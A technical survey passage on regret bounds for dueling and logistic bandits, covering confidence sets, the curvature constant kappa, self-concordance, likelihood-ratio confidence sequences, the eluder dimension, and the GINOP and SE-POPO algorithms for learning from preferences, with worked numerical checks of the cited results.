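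Saha and Gopalan extend the method to duels but require an eigenvalue of only 1. This can't be enough, because with one feature, a single comparison at $x = 1$ meets the condition, yet the MLE is infinite whichever option wins. With ten features and the bounds they assume on the features and $\theta^*$, the gradient argument requires an eigenvalue of about 22,000 for 95% confidence. Choosing pairs at random takes at least 100,000 rounds to reach that value, and the algorithm incurs the regret of random choice throughout.

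*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) follows Li, Lu and Zhou in treating the smallest eigenvalue of the average $xx^\top$ over all pairs as a constant. But for features of length at most 1, this eigenvalue is at most $1/d$, so treating it as a constant hides a factor of the dimension $d$.

### From a confidence set to a regret bound

Saha and Gopalan use the likelihood theory only for estimation and design a separate rule for choosing pairs. They do this because an ordinary bandit algorithm, treating each pair as one action, would choose the pair with the largest plausible reward difference. This would match a strong option against a weak one, and the weak one would add to the regret, which counts both options in a duel.

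In each round $t$, $\hat\theta$ and $V$ are computed from the comparisons made before round $t$. Let $\beta$ be the radius of the confidence set, so that $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_V \le \beta$ in every round, and let $w(a,b) = \|\phi(a)-\phi(b)\|_{V^{-1}}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated reward difference between $a$ and $b$ differs from the true difference by at most $\beta\,w(a,b)$.

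The rule first collects the plausible winners, the options $a$ for which

$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)+\beta\,w(a,b) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every other option } b .$$

It then compares the two plausible winners with the largest $w$, the pair about which the learner is most uncertain.

The best option $a^*$ is always a plausible winner, since its true advantage over any $b$ is at least zero and the estimate is off by at most $\beta\,w(a^*,b)$. Now take any plausible winner $a$. Its own condition, applied to $b = a^*$, gives $\hat r(a^*)-\hat r(a) \le \beta\,w(a,a^*)$. Adding the estimation error gives

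$$r(a^*)-r(a) \;\le\; 2\beta\,w(a,a^*) \;\le\; 2\beta\,w(a_t,b_t),$$

where the last step holds because $a$ and $a^*$ are both candidates and the rule chose the pair with the largest $w$. Both chosen options satisfy this inequality, so the regret of round $t$ is at most $2\beta w_t$, with $w_t = w(a_t,b_t)$.

It remains to show that the learner cannot keep finding uncertain pairs. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant of $V$ by exactly $1+w_t^2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the determinant can't exceed $(1+T/d)^d$ after $T$ rounds, and $w_t$ never exceeds 1, so

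$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t^2 \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^T\log(1+w_t^2) \;\le\; 2d\log\big(1+\tfrac Td\big).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the total regret:

$$R_T \;\le\; 2\beta\sum_{t=1}^T w_t \;\le\; 2\beta\sqrt{2dT\log\big(1+\tfrac Td\big)} .$$

The radius $\beta$ for the MLE is itself of order $\kappa\sqrt d$, apart from logarithms, so the regret is of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$.

Whether this regret bound is useful depends on the factor $\kappa$. With ten features, rewards that differ by up to 5, and 95% confidence, the bound for win-or-loss answers and the MLE falls below the worst possible regret, $5T$, after about 45 million rounds. If the same rule uses least squares on graded answers with noise scale 1, this takes about 3,100 rounds. Better analyses of the logistic link reduce this gap considerably.

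### Other rules for choosing the pair

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, compare the main rules for linear rewards. The rule analysed above appears there as Saha (2021), the published version of Saha and Gopalan's work. Bengs and colleagues (2022) instead choose the first option greedily and then look for a competitive opponent. In a simple version, $a_t$ has the highest estimated reward and $b_t$ maximises

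$$\hat r(b)+\beta\,w(b,a_t).$$

The best option scores at most $b_t$ on this criterion, and a calculation like the one above bounds the regret of the round by $1.5\,\beta w_t$. The total regret is again of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, and the search is easier because the learner examines options one at a time instead of in pairs. A 2024 Thompson sampling method, which draws a random plausible parameter and acts on it, has the same rate.

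Di and colleagues (2024) work in phases with a shrinking set of active options. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give their regret as

$$d\kappa\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t^2}+d\kappa^2$$

up to logarithms, where $\eta_t^2$ is the variance of the label in round $t$. If nearly all answers were predictable, the first term would be small. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a logistic link, though, a learner with low regret mostly compares two options of nearly equal reward. Their labels are close to coin tosses, with variance near 1/4, so the sum is close to $T/4$ and the rate returns to $\kappa d\sqrt T$. The bound can therefore be much smaller than that only while the learner is still making obvious, and often costly, comparisons.

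Saha and Gopalan prove that no algorithm can have regret below order $\sqrt{dT}$ in general, which is smaller than $d\sqrt T$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$. When each round offers only $K$ options, their second algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, within a factor of $\sqrt{\log K}$ of this lower bound. Its structure is based on the staged algorithm of Li, Lu and Zhou, which had improved on the regret bound of Filippi and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

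Sorting the comparisons into stages restores something close to a fixed design. The algorithm assigns a pair to a stage based on the pair's uncertainty and estimates from earlier stages, but not on the answers within the stage. The errors are therefore independent given the pairs in the stage, and one can bound the error in each reward difference separately instead of the whole error vector $\hat\theta-\theta^*$. With $K$ options there are fewer than $K^2$ differences, so the bound has a factor of about $\sqrt{\log K}$ instead of $\sqrt d$. For the MLE, the remainder of its linear approximation must also be small, which again requires enough random comparisons in advance. Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm has a weaker guarantee but often did better in their experiments.

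### Borda regret

Regret in rewards makes sense only if each option has a reward. Real preferences can contain cycles, for example among basketball teams. A criterion that always makes sense is the Borda score $B(i) = \frac1K\sum_j p_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$. It is the chance of beating a random opponent. Wu and colleagues study the regret

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(2B(i^*)-B(i_t)-B(j_t)\big),$$

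where $i^*$ has the highest Borda score. They assume $p_{ij} = \sigma(\phi_{ij}^\top\theta^*)$ for some link, with a separate feature vector for each pair. This vector need not be a difference between the features of the two options, so cycles are possible.

Comparing an option with a random opponent gives an unbiased measurement of the option's Borda score. If regret counted only the first option, any good bandit algorithm would therefore achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. But regret also counts the opponent, which is usually not the best option, so drawing one at random in every round adds a fixed amount of regret per round and makes total regret proportional to $T$.

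Wu and colleagues prove that choosing opponents more cleverly cannot avoid this conflict. In their hard example, half of the options are good and half are bad. A good option beats another good one with probability 1/2 and a bad one with probability near 3/4. Small deviations from 3/4 determine which good option is best, so the learner can find it only by comparing good options with bad ones. Each such comparison adds about 1/4 to the Borda regret.

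The exponent follows from balancing two costs. If the learner spends $N$ rounds exploring pairs that cover all directions evenly, the estimated probabilities have errors of order $d/\sqrt N$. Acting on them for the remaining rounds costs up to order $Td/\sqrt N$. The total,

$$N+\frac{Td}{\sqrt N},$$

is smallest when $N$ is of order $(dT)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of the same order. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ and match it, up to logarithms, with an algorithm that explores first and then commits to one option. For few options, the upper bound improves to $(d\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They obtain the same rate with a linear link when $\theta^*$ may change every round.

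The slower rate comes from dropping the common reward scale, not from using the Borda score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest reward also has the highest Borda score. Since the logistic slope is at most 1/4, Borda regret is at most half of $R_T$, so the algorithms with rate $\sqrt T$ apply. The hard example does not limit them because, with a common reward scale, comparing two good options reveals which is better.

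### Kernel and neural rewards

All the regret bounds with rate $\kappa d\sqrt T$ assume linear rewards. A kernel method replaces the features by a function $k(a,a')$ that measures how similar two options are, which is equivalent to a linear model with possibly infinitely many features. The estimated reward function is then a weighted sum over the comparisons so far,

$$\hat f = \sum_i c_i\,\big(k(\cdot,a_i)-k(\cdot,b_i)\big),$$

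and only the weights $c_i$ remain to be found. With a squared-norm penalty of strength $\lambda$, they satisfy

$$\text{graded answers:}\;\; \lambda c_i = z_i-\big(\hat f(a_i)-\hat f(b_i)\big), \qquad \text{win-or-loss labels:}\;\; \lambda c_i = y_i-\sigma\big(\hat f(a_i)-\hat f(b_i)\big).$$

As with linear rewards, the equations for graded answers (kernel ridge regression) have an explicit solution, but those for labels do not. The search for the weights also gets harder over time, because their number grows with every comparison.

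The self-normalised bound still has a counterpart when the number of features is infinite. Let $K_T$ be the matrix of kernel values between the feature differences of the $T$ comparisons. The information gain,

$$\Gamma_T = \max\,\tfrac12\log\det\big(I+K_T/\lambda\big),$$

with the maximum over all possible choices of pairs, takes the place of $d$. For a linear kernel, this determinant equals $\det(V_T)/\lambda^d$, the one in the self-normalised bound, and $\Gamma_T$ is at most $\frac d2\log(1+T/(\lambda d))$. For least squares, the regret derivation above then gives a rate of $\Gamma_T\sqrt T$.

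Four papers fit a logistic model but choose pairs differently. Xu and colleagues (2024), Pásztor and colleagues (2024) and Kayal and colleagues (2025) use kernels, while Verma and colleagues (2025) use wide neural networks. The table follows the summary by Ben Yahmed and colleagues and omits logarithmic factors.

| Paper | Choice of pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Keep one option from the previous round and add the one with the highest plausible chance of beating it | $(\Gamma_T T)^{3/4}$ |
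| Pásztor and colleagues | Choose a leader and then an opponent by a rule from game theory | $\kappa^2\,\Gamma_T\sqrt T$ |
| Kayal and colleagues | Work in phases and choose among plausible winners | No dependence on $\kappa$ |
| Verma and colleagues | Choose a leader and then an opponent | $\kappa\,\tilde d\sqrt T$ |

A bound that grows more slowly with $T$ can still be larger at realistic sample sizes. With $\Gamma_T = 20$ and a million rounds, the term $(\Gamma_T T)^{3/4}$ in the bound of Xu and colleagues is about 300,000, while $\Gamma_T\sqrt T$ in the bound of Pásztor and colleagues is 20,000. But the second bound also has a factor of $\kappa^2$, which is about 22,600 if reward differences reach 5. This makes it over a thousand times larger than the first, unless the constants omitted from the first include a similar factor. Kayal and colleagues avoid this problem, plausibly because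 only options with similar rewards remain after the first phases, and the link function is steep when reward differences are small.

Training changes each weight of a very wide neural network so little that the output is almost linear in the change, with the gradient at the starting weights as the feature vector. Verma and colleagues use this approximation to apply the linear theory to neural networks, with an effective dimension $\tilde d$ that counts how many directions of the very large feature space the options effectively occupy. Because the approximation keeps the features fixed during training, as Zhu and colleagues did for language models, the guarantee does not account for any benefit from learning new features. Ben Yahmed and colleagues treat general classes of reward functions without this approximation, using log loss and choosing both options in a single optimisation step.

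## What nearly certain comparisons cost

Most of the regret bounds for duels grow in proportion to the curvature constant $\kappa$, the reciprocal of the link's smallest slope. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, reward differences can reach 10 and $\kappa$ exceeds 22,000, as Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out. The bounds for graded answers have no such factor. Part of this gap exists because we learn very little from a nearly certain answer, but much of it comes from how the bounds are proved. A series of papers since 2020 has moved $\kappa$ out of the main term.

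### One lopsided pair

When two options differ by 10 in reward, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and only those rare wins show how large the difference is. By the Cramér–Rao bound, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million direct comparisons, while 400 are enough for two equally good options. Changing the loss function can't reduce these numbers, but recording decision times would add information.

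A learner that can choose which pairs to compare can manage with far fewer answers. Suppose four other options have rewards spaced evenly between the two, so that neighbours differ by 2. Comparing only neighbours and adding up the five estimated differences gives the same standard error with about 24,000 answers in total.

The worst-case proofs apply the smallest slope that the assumptions allow to every comparison. If a learner compared only options whose rewards differ by at most 1, every slope would be at least 0.197, but the bound would still use 0.000045. Agrawal, Tulabandhula and Avadhanula (2020), in *A Tractable Online Learning Algorithm for the Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandit*, make the same criticism of earlier work on a retailer that chooses which products to offer. Their regret bound has the form $d\sqrt T+\kappa$ instead of $\kappa\sqrt T$, so $\kappa$ does not affect the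 rate if it is at most of order $\sqrt T$.

### A slope that changes slowly

The logistic function satisfies $\sigma'' = \sigma'(1-2\sigma)$, and therefore

$$|\sigma''(t)| \le \sigma'(t).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is self-concordant, meaning that the ratio $|\sigma''|/\sigma'$ never exceeds 1. *Almost Free* (Liu, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) shows why one should bound this ratio directly. Bounding its numerator and denominator separately over reward differences up to $s$ gives only a bound of order $e^s$.

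Self-concordance means that the logarithm of the slope changes by at most 1 when the reward difference changes by 1, so the slope itself changes by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$. It also bounds the average slope between two reward differences $u$ and $t$. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) lists this inequality among its tools:

$$\int_0^1\sigma'\big(u+v(t-u)\big)\,dv \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma'(u)}{1+|t-u|}.$$

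If the true reward difference is 0 and the estimate is 1, the average slope of the logistic function between them is 0.231. The inequality gives a lower bound of 0.125 on this average, while the smallest slope over all differences up to 10 is 0.000045.

The gradient argument of Filippi and colleagues uses exactly this average slope. With a penalty of $\lambda\|\theta\|^2/2$, the error $\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta^*$ of the MLE satisfies

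$$G\Delta = S-\lambda\theta^*, \qquad G = \sum_i\alpha_i x_i x_i^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $S$ is the noise sum and $\alpha_i$ the average slope for comparison $i$, as before. Instead of replacing every $\alpha_i$ by the minimum slope $\gamma$, one can now compare $G$ with the matrix

$$H = \sum_i\sigma'(x_i^\top\theta^*)\,x_i x_i^\top+\lambda I,$$

in which each pair has its own slope at the truth. If $D$ is the largest error in the estimated reward difference of any compared pair, $G$ is at least $H/(1+D)$ in every direction, so

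$$\|\Delta\|_H \;\le\; (1+D)\big(\|S\|_{H^{-1}}+\sqrt\lambda\,B\big),$$

where $B$ is the limit on the length of $\theta^*$. When true and estimated reward differences lie between −10 and 10, $1+D$ is at most 21, and it approaches 1 as the estimate improves.

### Noise with the right variance

We still need to bound the noise $S$ in the norm weighted by $H^{-1}$. The self-normalised bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is loose here because it uses a noise scale of $1/2$ for every label, and converting it to the new norm adds a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. But a label's variance equals its slope, so a pair with a small weight in $H$ also has little noise.

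Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, proved a bound that uses the variance. *Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits* (2024) restates it and adapts it to an MLE without a penalty. The proof resembles that of the self-normalised bound, but starts from a different inequality for the error $\varepsilon_i = y_i-\sigma(x_i^\top\theta^*)$:

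$$\mathbb E\big[e^{a\varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; e^{a^2\sigma'(x_i^\top\theta^*)} \quad\text{for } |a|\le 1 .$$

Some restriction on $a$ is unavoidable. When an option wins despite having a reward lower by 10, the outcome is 148 standard deviations from its mean, so the rescaled noise has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. A sufficiently large penalty $\lambda$ limits the effect of these rare events. With $\lambda$ of order $d\log(T/\delta)$, the norm $\|S\|_{H^{-1}}$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d\log(T/\delta)}$, with no factor of $\kappa$.

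The effect on regret is easiest to see in a logistic bandit, where the learner picks one option per round and sees a binary label, such as a click. Let $r_t$ be the reward of the chosen option $x_t$, let $r_*$ be the highest available reward, and measure regret in click probabilities. Write $\beta$ for the bound on $\|\Delta\|_H$ and $w_t = \|x_t\|_{H^{-1}}$. A learner that picks the option with the highest plausible reward has $r_*-r_t \le 2\beta w_t$. A second-order expansion of the link then gives

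$$\sigma(r_*)-\sigma(r_t) \;\le\; 2\beta\,\sigma'(r_t)\,w_t+C\beta^2w_t^2 .$$

By the same determinant argument as for duels, the sum of $\sigma'(r_t)w_t^2$ over all rounds is at most of order $d\log T$. The first terms therefore add up to at most order

$$\beta\sqrt{d\log T}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\sigma'(r_t)} .$$

The second terms contain $w_t^2$ without the slope, so their sum can be larger by a factor of $\kappa$, but it grows only logarithmically with $T$. As a result, $\kappa$ multiplies a logarithm in a lower-order term instead of $\sqrt T$ in the main term.

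Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, sharpened the main term to order $d\sqrt{\sigma'_*T}$, where $\sigma'_*$ is the slope at the best option. Because $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, options with similar click probabilities have similar slopes, so a learner with low regret has $\sum_t\sigma'(r_t)$ close to $\sigma'_*T$. A small slope then reduces regret, because even large errors in the reward hardly change the number of clicks. If the best advertisement has a 1% click rate, the main term is a fifth of its value at a 50% click rate. When regret is measured in rewards instead of clicks, the rate is $d\sqrt{T/\sigma'_*}$, which is larger at a 1% click rate than at 50%.

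### Likelihood ratios

The matrix $H$ depends on the unknown $\theta^*$, so a learner cannot compute the confidence ellipsoid directly. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, avoid this by using the likelihood itself. If $\mathcal L(\theta)$ is the total negative log-likelihood and $\hat\theta$ the MLE within the norm limit, their confidence set is

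$$\big\{\theta:\ \|\theta\|\le B,\ \ \mathcal L(\theta)-\mathcal L(\hat\theta)\le\beta^2\big\}.$$

The set contains every parameter that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It is convex, and it is narrower in directions where the data are more informative.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio $e^{\mathcal L(\theta^*)-\mathcal L(\theta)}$ for each fixed $\theta$, and needs neither a slope nor a Taylor expansion. Each new comparison multiplies this ratio by the probability of the answer under $\theta$ divided by its probability under $\theta^*$. Under the true model, this factor has expected value 1 however the learner chose the pair, so a new comparison doesn't change the ratio's expected value. The same is true of the ratio's average over all allowed $\theta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ that average stays below $1/\delta$ in every round.

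Now consider only parameters near the MLE. Shrink the set of allowed parameters towards $\hat\theta$ by a factor $c$. The smaller copy contains a fraction $c^d$ of the original volume, and no parameter in it is further than $2Bc$ from $\hat\theta$. If $L$ is the largest gradient of $\mathcal L$, the loss in this copy exceeds $\mathcal L(\hat\theta)$ by at most $2BLc$. The copy's contribution to the average must also stay below $1/\delta$, so

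$$c^d\,e^{\mathcal L(\theta^*)-\mathcal L(\hat\theta)-2BLc}\le\frac1\delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal L(\theta^*)-\mathcal L(\hat\theta)\le\log\frac1\delta+d\log\frac1c+2BLc .$$

Choosing the best $c$ gives

$$\beta^2 = \log\frac1\delta+d\log\max\Big(e,\frac{2eBL}{d}\Big), \qquad L\le\Big(1+\frac B2\Big)n$$

for binary labels and feature differences of length at most 1. The reward range appears only inside a logarithm. With 100 parameters, 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, $\beta^2$ is 919 if reward differences can reach 5 and 1,042 if they can reach 10. Between these two cases $\kappa$ rises from 150 to 22,000.

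Self-concordance comes back in when one wants an ellipsoid, which makes choosing an option easier. Lee and colleagues prove

$$\|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|^2_{\nabla^2\mathcal L(\hat\theta)} \;\le\; 2(1+RB)\,\beta^2,$$

where $R$ is the self-concordance constant, equal to 1 for the logistic link. In the example with differences up to 5, suppose that every compared pair is close in estimated reward. The typical error in a reward difference is then at most 2.1, while the gradient argument with the minimum slope gave 16. If every compared pair has an estimated difference of 5, the new bound is 13, which is above the largest error that the assumptions allow. The improvement helps with close pairs, and nearly certain pairs remain uninformative.

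The same theory covers linear regression with normal noise. The link is the identity, so its slope is constant, $R = 0$, and the factor $1+RB$ equals 1. The loss is exactly quadratic, so the likelihood set is an ellipsoid, except where the norm limit cuts it off. Because the curvature is the same everywhere, the bounds for least squares on graded answers have no $\kappa$. The logistic bounds approach this behaviour when the slope varies little over the relevant pairs.

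### A one-pass estimator

The likelihood set still requires refitting the MLE to all past comparisons. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, replace it with an estimator that uses each label once and then discards it. After seeing a label $y_t$ for features $x_t$, the learner approximates the latest log loss by a quadratic function and adds a penalty for moving away from the current estimate:

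$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t+\Big(\sigma'_t\,x_tx_t^\top+\frac1\eta H_t\Big)^{-1}\big(y_t-\sigma(x_t^\top\theta_t)\big)x_t .$$

Here $\sigma'_t$ is the slope at the current estimate, $\eta = 1+B$, and $H_t$ is $\lambda I$ plus a sum of earlier $xx^\top$ matrices weighted by estimated slopes. If the result exceeds the norm limit, the learner minimises the same quadratic function within the limit. Each update takes the same time however many comparisons came before, so the method keeps much of the computational convenience of least squares while working on binary labels.

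The radius of the resulting confidence ellipsoid does not depend on $\kappa$. The main difficulty in the proof is that $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on the latest label. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the loss of $\theta_{t+1}$ with the averaged loss of a normal distribution of parameters centred on $\theta_t$, which the learner could have fixed before seeing the label. A likelihood-ratio argument like the one above bounds the difference between this averaged loss and the loss of the true parameter.

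A radius without $\kappa$ can still be very large. For the example with 100 parameters and differences up to 5, the theorem requires $\lambda = 8{,}400$. Even if the two items in every compared pair have nearly equal rewards, 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the 100 directions add only about 25 to $H_t$ in each direction. The set then excludes none of the allowed parameters. The data would not have as much weight as the penalty until there were over 3 million comparisons.

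In simulations of logistic bandits with $\kappa$ equal to 21, 137 and 963, the method of Lee and colleagues had the lowest regret but required the most computation. The one-pass estimator had slightly more regret and ran much faster. On Poisson count data, it reduced the computation by a factor of about 1,000. Its proven regret bound has a main term of order $d\sqrt{\sigma'_*T}$, ignoring logarithms and powers of $B$, plus a term of order $\kappa d^2$, where $\sigma'_*$ is the average slope at the best option in each round and $\kappa$ covers every parameter within the norm limit, not only the true one.

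### GINOP

Duels can be more informative than single binary labels. When a logistic bandit repeatedly picks the best option, the slope depends on that option's reward, so the labels may be nearly certain. In a duel, the slope depends on the difference between the two rewards, so it is close to its maximum of 1/4 when both options are near-best, and exactly 1/4 when the best option is compared with itself. If the best option's reward is 5, a click label has a slope of 0.0066, so a duel with a nearly equal option is about 38 times as informative.

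GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues from September 2026, exploits this fact for general classes of reward functions. It estimates the reward function $\hat f$ by maximum likelihood and keeps every candidate whose total log loss exceeds that of $\hat f$ by at most a radius $\beta_t$. For two options $a$ and $b$, let $\omega(a,b)$ be the largest disagreement about their reward difference among the remaining candidates. The algorithm then compares the pair that maximises

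$$\hat f(a)+\hat f(b)+\omega(a,b).$$

The first two terms favour good options. The last term favours pairs that the learner is uncertain about, and it is zero when $a = b$.

A short argument shows that the regret of a round is at most $\omega(a,b)$ for the chosen pair. The truth $f^*$ lies in the confidence set, so

$$f^*(a^*)-f^*(a) \;\le\; \hat f(a^*)-\hat f(a)+\omega(a^*,a).$$

The chosen pair scores at least as high as the pair $(a^*,a)$, which means $\hat f(a^*)+\omega(a^*,a) \le \hat f(b)+\omega(a,b)$. Substituting this gives

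$$f^*(a^*)-f^*(a) \;\le\; \hat f(b)-\hat f(a)+\omega(a,b).$$

The same inequality holds with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, and averaging the two cancels the estimated rewards.

The remaining step bounds the sum of these uncertainties. If both chosen options are nearly best, their slope is close to 1/4 and the comparison is informative. If they differ by a lot, the slope may be small, but at least one of them must be well below the best, so the round also has high regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this link between slope and regret to confine the lopsided rounds to a separate term. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order

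$$\sqrt{\frac{d_\sigma\,T\log N}{\sigma'_*}}+\kappa\,d_\sigma^2\log N, \qquad \sigma'_* = \tfrac14 .$$

Here $\log N$ measures the size of the function class, and $d_\sigma$ measures how many informative comparisons the class can require. For linear rewards, both are of order $d$, so the bound becomes $2d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$. The table shows where $\kappa$ remains in the main results and omits logarithms and powers of the reward range.

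| Method | Observation | Main term | Term with $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippi and colleagues | Label for one option | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | Included in the main term |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Choice from a set of products | $d\sqrt T$ | $\kappa$ |
| Abeille and colleagues | Label for one option | $d\sqrt{\sigma'_*T}$ | $\kappa$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Label for one option | $d\sqrt{\sigma'_*T}$ | $\kappa d^2$ |
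| Ben Yahmed and colleagues, linear rewards | Winner of a duel | $2d\sqrt T$ | $\kappa d^3$ |

The term with $\kappa$ is smaller than the main term only when the number of rounds $T$ is very large. With ten features and rewards between −5 and 5, $\kappa d^3$ is about 22 million. If the omitted constants and logarithms are similar, the main term reaches that size only when $T$ is about a trillion. For any number of rounds that people could label, most of the bound still comes from nearly certain comparisons.

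Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. This holds for the rate in the main term. Near the optimum, a binary duel carries as much information as a graded comparison whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, so duels need four times as many answers as graded comparisons with unit noise, however wide the reward range. The conclusion does not hold for the early rounds, because the $\kappa$ term has no counterpart for graded answers.

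Their simulations ran for 2,000 rounds with 30 options, averaged over 20 trials. GINOP had lower regret than three earlier methods for linear rewards in ten dimensions, and than two neural methods for a cosine-shaped reward. With a kernel model, its regret curve was similar to that of the phased method of Kayal and colleagues, whose bound also avoids $\kappa$, while two methods with $\kappa$ in their design did worse. The authors attribute the gaps to the treatment of $\kappa$, but the methods also choose pairs by different rules, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

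The regret theorem cannot explain these results either. In the linear experiment, the main term is about 900, while $\kappa d^3$ is at least 4,000, since $\kappa$ is never below 4. For rewards between $-M$ and $M$, the theoretical radius is

$$\beta_t = \frac52+60(2M+1)\log\frac{N\,(e+\log(1+t))}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 1/T^2$ and $\log N$ near $d\log T$, this radius exceeds the largest possible difference in total log loss after 2,000 comparisons, so the confidence set would not exclude any function. The simulations presumably used a smaller radius.

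### How often a learner can be surprised

The quantity $d_\sigma$ is a version of the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It replaces the number of features when rewards are not linear. An option is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier options if some candidate function has a total squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ against the true function on the earlier options, but is off by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every option is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it, for a single $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$. It limits how often a function that fits all earlier data well can be badly wrong about the next option. For linear functions it is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

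Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, measure errors by expected excess log loss instead of squared error and prove a lower bound on the dimension for models with a curved link. For the logistic link, $d\ge2$ and $B \ge 4$, the dimension can be at least

$$\frac{d-1}{4b}\,e^{b/4300}, \qquad b = \min(\lfloor B\rfloor,\,d-1).$$

The global dimension grows exponentially with the reward range when there are enough features, so any regret proof with it in the main term brings back the exponential factor that self-concordance had removed.

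The lower bound is too small to be informative at realistic reward ranges. With 100 features and $B = 5$, it equals about 5, far less than the dimension of a linear model. Its exponent is tiny because a single formula covers every $B$ down to 4. Substituting the logistic link into the more general theorem gives an exponent near $B/40$ for large $B$, but even then the bound exceeds $d$ only once $B$ reaches about 290. The result therefore shows that the global dimension is the wrong tool in principle, but not how large that dimension is for rewards between −5 and 5.

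There are two ways to avoid the global dimension. Bakhtiari and colleagues count only candidates whose excess loss is small, of order $1/\kappa$. The slope hardly varies within this neighbourhood, so the dimension is again about $d$ times a logarithm. The regret from the rounds before the learner reaches the neighbourhood adds a term of order $e^B$, ignoring $d$, logarithms and powers of $B$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that this term can grow linearly with $T$, which would make the bound useless. The logistic bound in the corrected version of the paper has no such linear term. In that version, Bakhtiari and colleagues thank Abeille, who co-wrote the GINOP paper, for finding a serious error in an earlier version, so the objection may apply only to the earlier one.

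GINOP's dimension keeps all the candidates but measures surprise differently. Past errors count by their excess log loss, while a new error $e$ in a reward difference counts as $\sigma'e^2$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope at the true difference. Suppose the true difference is −10 and a candidate predicts +10. The expected excess log loss is about 10, but $\sigma'e^2$ is only 0.018, so this error hardly counts as a surprise. For linear rewards, self-concordance then gives a dimension of order $d$ times a logarithm and a factor that grows only linearly with the reward range. Ben Yahmed and colleagues still account for large errors on lopsided pairs, in the term with $\kappa$.

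### Better comparison partners for language models

Online learning from human feedback has the same problem. A language model repeatedly generates answers, judges compare them, and the developers update the model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that every earlier guarantee for this setting under the Bradley–Terry model required a number of samples that grows exponentially with the reward range $R$. Researchers had conjectured that this exponential growth might be unavoidable.

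Much of the difficulty comes from the choice of which answer to compare against. Some methods compare each new answer with one from the initial model. If the initial model's answer is far worse, two good answers both beat it almost every time, even when one is clearly better. An answer whose reward is 9 higher than the initial model's wins 99.988% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 10 higher wins 99.995%. Compared directly, the second answer would beat the first 73% of the time.

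The algorithm SE-POPO therefore replaces the partner in stages. In the first stage, the initial model supplies the second answer in every comparison. The algorithm searches for a policy that beats this partner as often as possible, adding an exploration bonus based on the predicted probability of winning instead of the reward. That policy becomes the partner for the next stage. The number of stages is $R$, rounded up.

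Each stage only has to improve the reward by a constant amount. If the partner has a much lower reward than the best answer, the best answer beats it almost always. A policy that nearly matches this win rate must then beat the partner well over half the time, so its reward is higher than the partner's by at least some constant. After about $R$ stages, the partner is nearly as good as the best policy. This is similar to measuring a large reward difference through intermediate options, except that the algorithm has to find those options itself.

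In the last stage, win rates translate into rewards without an exponential factor. For a best answer $a^*$, another answer $a$ and a partner $b$, Chen and colleagues prove that if $r(a)-r(b)\le 1$, then

$$r(a^*)-r(a) \;\le\; 20R\,\big(P(a^*\text{ beats }b)-P(a\text{ beats }b)\big).$$

Finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $dR^7\log N/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to other logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions.

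A factor of $e^R$ in the error corresponds to $e^{2R}$ in the number of samples, and $R^7$ becomes smaller than $e^{2R}$ only when $R$ exceeds about 6.6. At $R = 10$ it is smaller by a factor of about 50. The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, which is not true of linear rewards with a logistic link. Chen and colleagues extend the result with a more general complexity measure, but for linear rewards that measure might grow with the reward range, as the global eluder dimension does.

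In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a reward model supplied the preferences. After three iterations, the win rate on held-out prompts was 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO (an earlier method with a reward-based bonus) and 73.3% for SE-POPO. Their length-corrected scores on the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2 were 36.1, 38.2 and 40.1, in the same order. The SE-POPO runs used a simplified bonus because sampling new answers during each update was too slow. Their answers were slightly longer than DPO's.

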